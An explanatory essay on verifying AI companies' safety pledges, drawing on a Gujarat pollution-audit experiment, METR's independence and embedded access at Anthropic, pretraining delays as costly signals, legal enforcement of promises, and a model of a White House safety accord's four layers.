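The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this arrangement distorted the audit results. The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants for two years and put a randomly chosen half, approximately, under new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random,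 a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but 59 percent actually did. At least 52 of every 93 clean reports were therefore false. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

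A clean report can be weak evidence that a company is keeping its pledge. Suppose an observer thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that it is, roughly where the scandal in the earlier model left people. A plant that broke the limit in Gujarat still had at least an 88 percent chance of a clean report, so a clean report from such an auditor would raise the observer's estimate only to about 22 percent. If false clean reports became 80 percent rarer, the same report would raise it to about 59 percent.

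Duflo and colleagues changed several audit rules together, so their main result can't show how much each one mattered. The regulator could also close plants that broke pollution limits, so accurate reports had consequences. The outside certification of Responsible Care, which had much weaker enforcement, produced no measurable benefit. AI auditors also have a harder job, because evaluators may disagree about whether a company monitors its models well enough, whereas engineers can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again.

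### The dispute over METR

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat because it is funded by donations. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take gifts from employees of the frontier companies. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the models, which it needs for evaluations and other research.

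METR's critics object to other ties. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating the models.

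METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some laboratory staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) praised this candor but compared METR to an accountant, who would generally have to withdraw from an audit after living with or dating someone at the company. By that standard, Gyges argued, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

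Stricter rules on conflicts of interest might help, but they are difficult to write. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, publishes minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the employment check in these conditions misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The conditions also don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced many of the forum's members to the same few charitable funders and a revolving door of staff.

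Even an unpaid evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, and this objection applies to almost any evaluator that a company can choose. Donors fund METR, which solves the problem of who pays, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators to let in.

The critics have shown that METR has reasons to be lenient, but not that it has been. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, covering the danger that models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR later updated the review to describe the changes it expected in the public version of the report, and promised a further review if any of the changes materially affected its opinions.

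METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private report. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The correction is small, but nobody outside the company could have made it without seeing the private report. A finding that prevented Anthropic from launching a product would be a harder test of METR's independence.

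The obvious replacements for METR have problems too. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems, but for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people consider this unlikely because the competition is so fierce. According to Olson, some people with Washington ties are thinking of founding their own evaluators, which the White House might trust more than Trump's opponents would.

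The Gujarat experiment suggests keeping expert evaluators but not letting companies choose them. A neutral body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each company at random and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. METR's social ties would matter less if its staff didn't know which company they would assess next, and if another team might check their work. But few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so the list would be short, and its members might all know the same people.

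### Access, publication and the power to stop a release

An independent auditor still needs access to what it audits. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its definition of independence rules out evaluators who own its shares.

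*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive findings. When METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, the published version had large redactions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company to justify them. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

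The members of that committee have to trust METR about evidence they can't see, so the audit has shifted the need for trust from Anthropic to METR. This helps people who trust METR more than Anthropic, but not those who think the two are too close. A second evaluator with the same access could reassure the doubters without publishing any secrets. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its models.

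The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with METR's work at Anthropic and the auditors that the White House accord calls for.

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can recheck the work | Who can act on a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody does so routinely | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | Chance | A central fund | Independent engineers | The state regulator |
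| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Other evaluators, if Anthropic admits them | Anthropic |
| The accord | Each company | Probably each company | The accord names nobody | The company's directors |

METR is in a better position than Gujarat's old auditors on payment, but a worse one on enforcement. If METR found in the middle of a launch that Anthropic had skipped a promised test, it could tell the public but couldn't delay the release. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given them. Amodei, who proposed the arrangement in September, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

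### Delays and pauses as costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a sincere leader will take and an insincere one finds too expensive to imitate. Suppose, in invented units, that delaying a model costs a company 50 and that looking responsible earns it 30. An insincere leader won't delay. A leader who values the extra safety at 40 will, because 30 + 40 is more than 50, so outsiders can infer from a delay that the leader values safety. If looking responsible were worth 60, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares or wants to influence a new law, both leaders would delay and outsiders would learn nothing.

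On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable.

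Amodei did not quantify the effect of the six-week delay. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. This is likely because smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the researchers may start the large run in January with better methods than they would have had in November.

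The estimate is of how much time the public gains, not what Anthropic loses. The company might still lose customers if a rival's next model comes out first. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, it probably costs the company little, which makes it weak evidence of sincerity. An insincere company might well have done the same if it was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was asking governments to regulate his industry. The pause on releases could be a stronger signal, since it keeps a finished product from paying customers. Its cost depends on how long it lasts and whether Anthropic had a model ready to sell.

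Outsiders can easily check the pause on releases, because they would notice a new model, but they can't check the training delay, because nobody outside had seen the original schedule. A company that had always planned to start in January could announce a six-week delay and give up nothing. METR's staff could confirm the old date if their access includes it. In the letter to Byrne four days later, White described the company's "voluntary steps" only by referring to Amodei's essay.

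OpenAI has also paused training on its own initiative, and the day before it signed the accord it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as NPR reported. The pause in training has the same weakness as Anthropic's delay, because OpenAI doesn't publish its schedules or how it divides its computing power. The shelved model is better evidence, because OpenAI had presumably spent a lot on training it and anyone could see that it hadn't come out. But OpenAI had just had a break-in and faced a class action, so releasing a model it had doubts about would have been a serious legal risk, and legal caution might have led to the same decision as concern for safety. Looking careful was also unusually valuable to OpenAI at the time.

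None of these actions commits the company to do the same next time, when it may have more to lose. A company could commit itself by posting a bond, which is money deposited with a bank that it would forfeit by contract if an auditor found that it had broken its pledge. In the earlier model, a bond of 120 would have the same effect as a fine of 120, which was just enough to make an insincere leader keep the pledge. A sincere leader would lose almost nothing unless the auditor made mistakes. If auditors wrongly found a breach 5 percent of the time, he would lose 6 on average. Unlike a delay, a bond is cheap for honest companies and expensive for dishonest ones. It needs no new law, but it does need an auditor whom both sides accept.

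### Promises with legal force

Courts can sometimes enforce promises that companies call voluntary. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over broken promises about privacy and accepted a legal order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue.

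However, seven years passed between the order and the penalty, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. The agency must also show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Users of a social network care who sees their photographs, but a customer choosing a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not care whether the maker tested it for knowledge of nerve agents. The most important safety promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce this way.

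California's law on frontier models addresses this problem directly. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Prosecutors don't have to show that a customer relied on the statement. A company can still rewrite its framework, as several have done, but it can't legally ignore it in secret. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which, like New York's, is small for these companies.

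Investors can claim much larger sums, and a public offering gives many more of them the right to sue. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over material errors in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's safety promises would therefore carry more legal risk after it sold shares, especially any that its prospectus described as already fulfilled. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the company's new owner later agreed to pay $265 million.

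But the law protects investors from losing money and does nothing directly for the public. If a company broke a safety pledge and its shares rose because its new model came out early, shareholders would have no loss to sue over. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by wording pledges carefully. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong, although it can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" companies "should" adopt the four layers, which looks more like an opinion than a fact. If promises carry more legal force, companies may therefore make fewer or weaker ones, as the Canadian chemical companies' reluctance to sign theirs suggests.

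Protecting whistleblowers has less of this drawback, because it affects what outsiders learn rather than what the company says. California's law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report certain dangers or breaches of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when a case brings penalties of more than $1 million, and it bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. In 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using agreements in this way. These protections cover only some subjects and some employees. An engineer who sees the company quietly abandon a promise that no law mentions may have nobody to report it to.

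### The accord in the earlier model

In the earlier model, a company keeps its pledge if c ≤ v + p(F + R), where c is the cost of keeping the pledge, v the leaders' scruples, p the chance that outsiders detect a breach, F the formal penalty and R the goodwill at stake. The table shows how each of the accord's four layers could affect these terms.

| Layer | What it could change | What it leaves alone |
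|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's ability to keep its pledge, and c, since a fault is often cheaper to fix when found early | v, F and R |
| Internal team to check the controls | The same, and p slightly, because more employees know about a breach | v, F and R |
| External auditor | p, if the findings reach the public | v and F |
| Committee of independent directors | The private cost to executives of a breach, if the directors punish them | v, F and p |

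The first two layers mostly help companies that already want to keep their word. They matter because the model assumed that companies can keep their pledges, yet in several of the 2026 incidents the companies apparently didn't notice at first what their AI systems were doing. Signing beside the president may also raise R a little for all six companies, since a public breach would embarrass him too.

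The effect of the third layer depends on who reads the auditor's report. In the earlier example, keeping the pledge cost 100, goodwill was worth 80, there was no fine, and outsiders detected half of all breaches. Suppose the auditor finds 80 percent of the breaches that would otherwise stay hidden. If it reports only to the directors, p stays at 0.5 and an insincere leader still expects to lose 40 by breaking the pledge. If it publishes its findings, p rises to 0.9 and the expected loss to 72. The insincere leader still breaks the pledge, because 72 is less than 100, but he is much more likely to be exposed.

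Publishing audits does more to help a sincere leader keep his pledge under pressure. In the example, where his scruples are worth 70 and p is 0.5, he gives up the pledge once it costs more than 110. With published audits, he holds out until it costs more than 142. Published audits would also reduce the smallest fine that makes the insincere leader keep his word, from 120 to about 31.

These numbers are based on the assumption that the auditor looks for broken promises. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company with very weak controls could therefore pass easily. If its only control were a weekly check of one log file, and someone did it every week, the auditor would have nothing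 to report.

The fourth layer could make up for the missing fine if the directors were willing to punish the chief executive. If they learn of 80 percent of breaches, an insincere chief executive would keep the pledge only if they imposed a loss of at least 75 on him, perhaps by cutting his pay or dismissing him. Directors rarely have much reason to do this when the breach made money for shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive once, and he returned about five days later.

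The accord does not change F, although legislators could. The companies could raise p themselves by letting their auditors publish what they find, but none of the December and January deadlines requires this.
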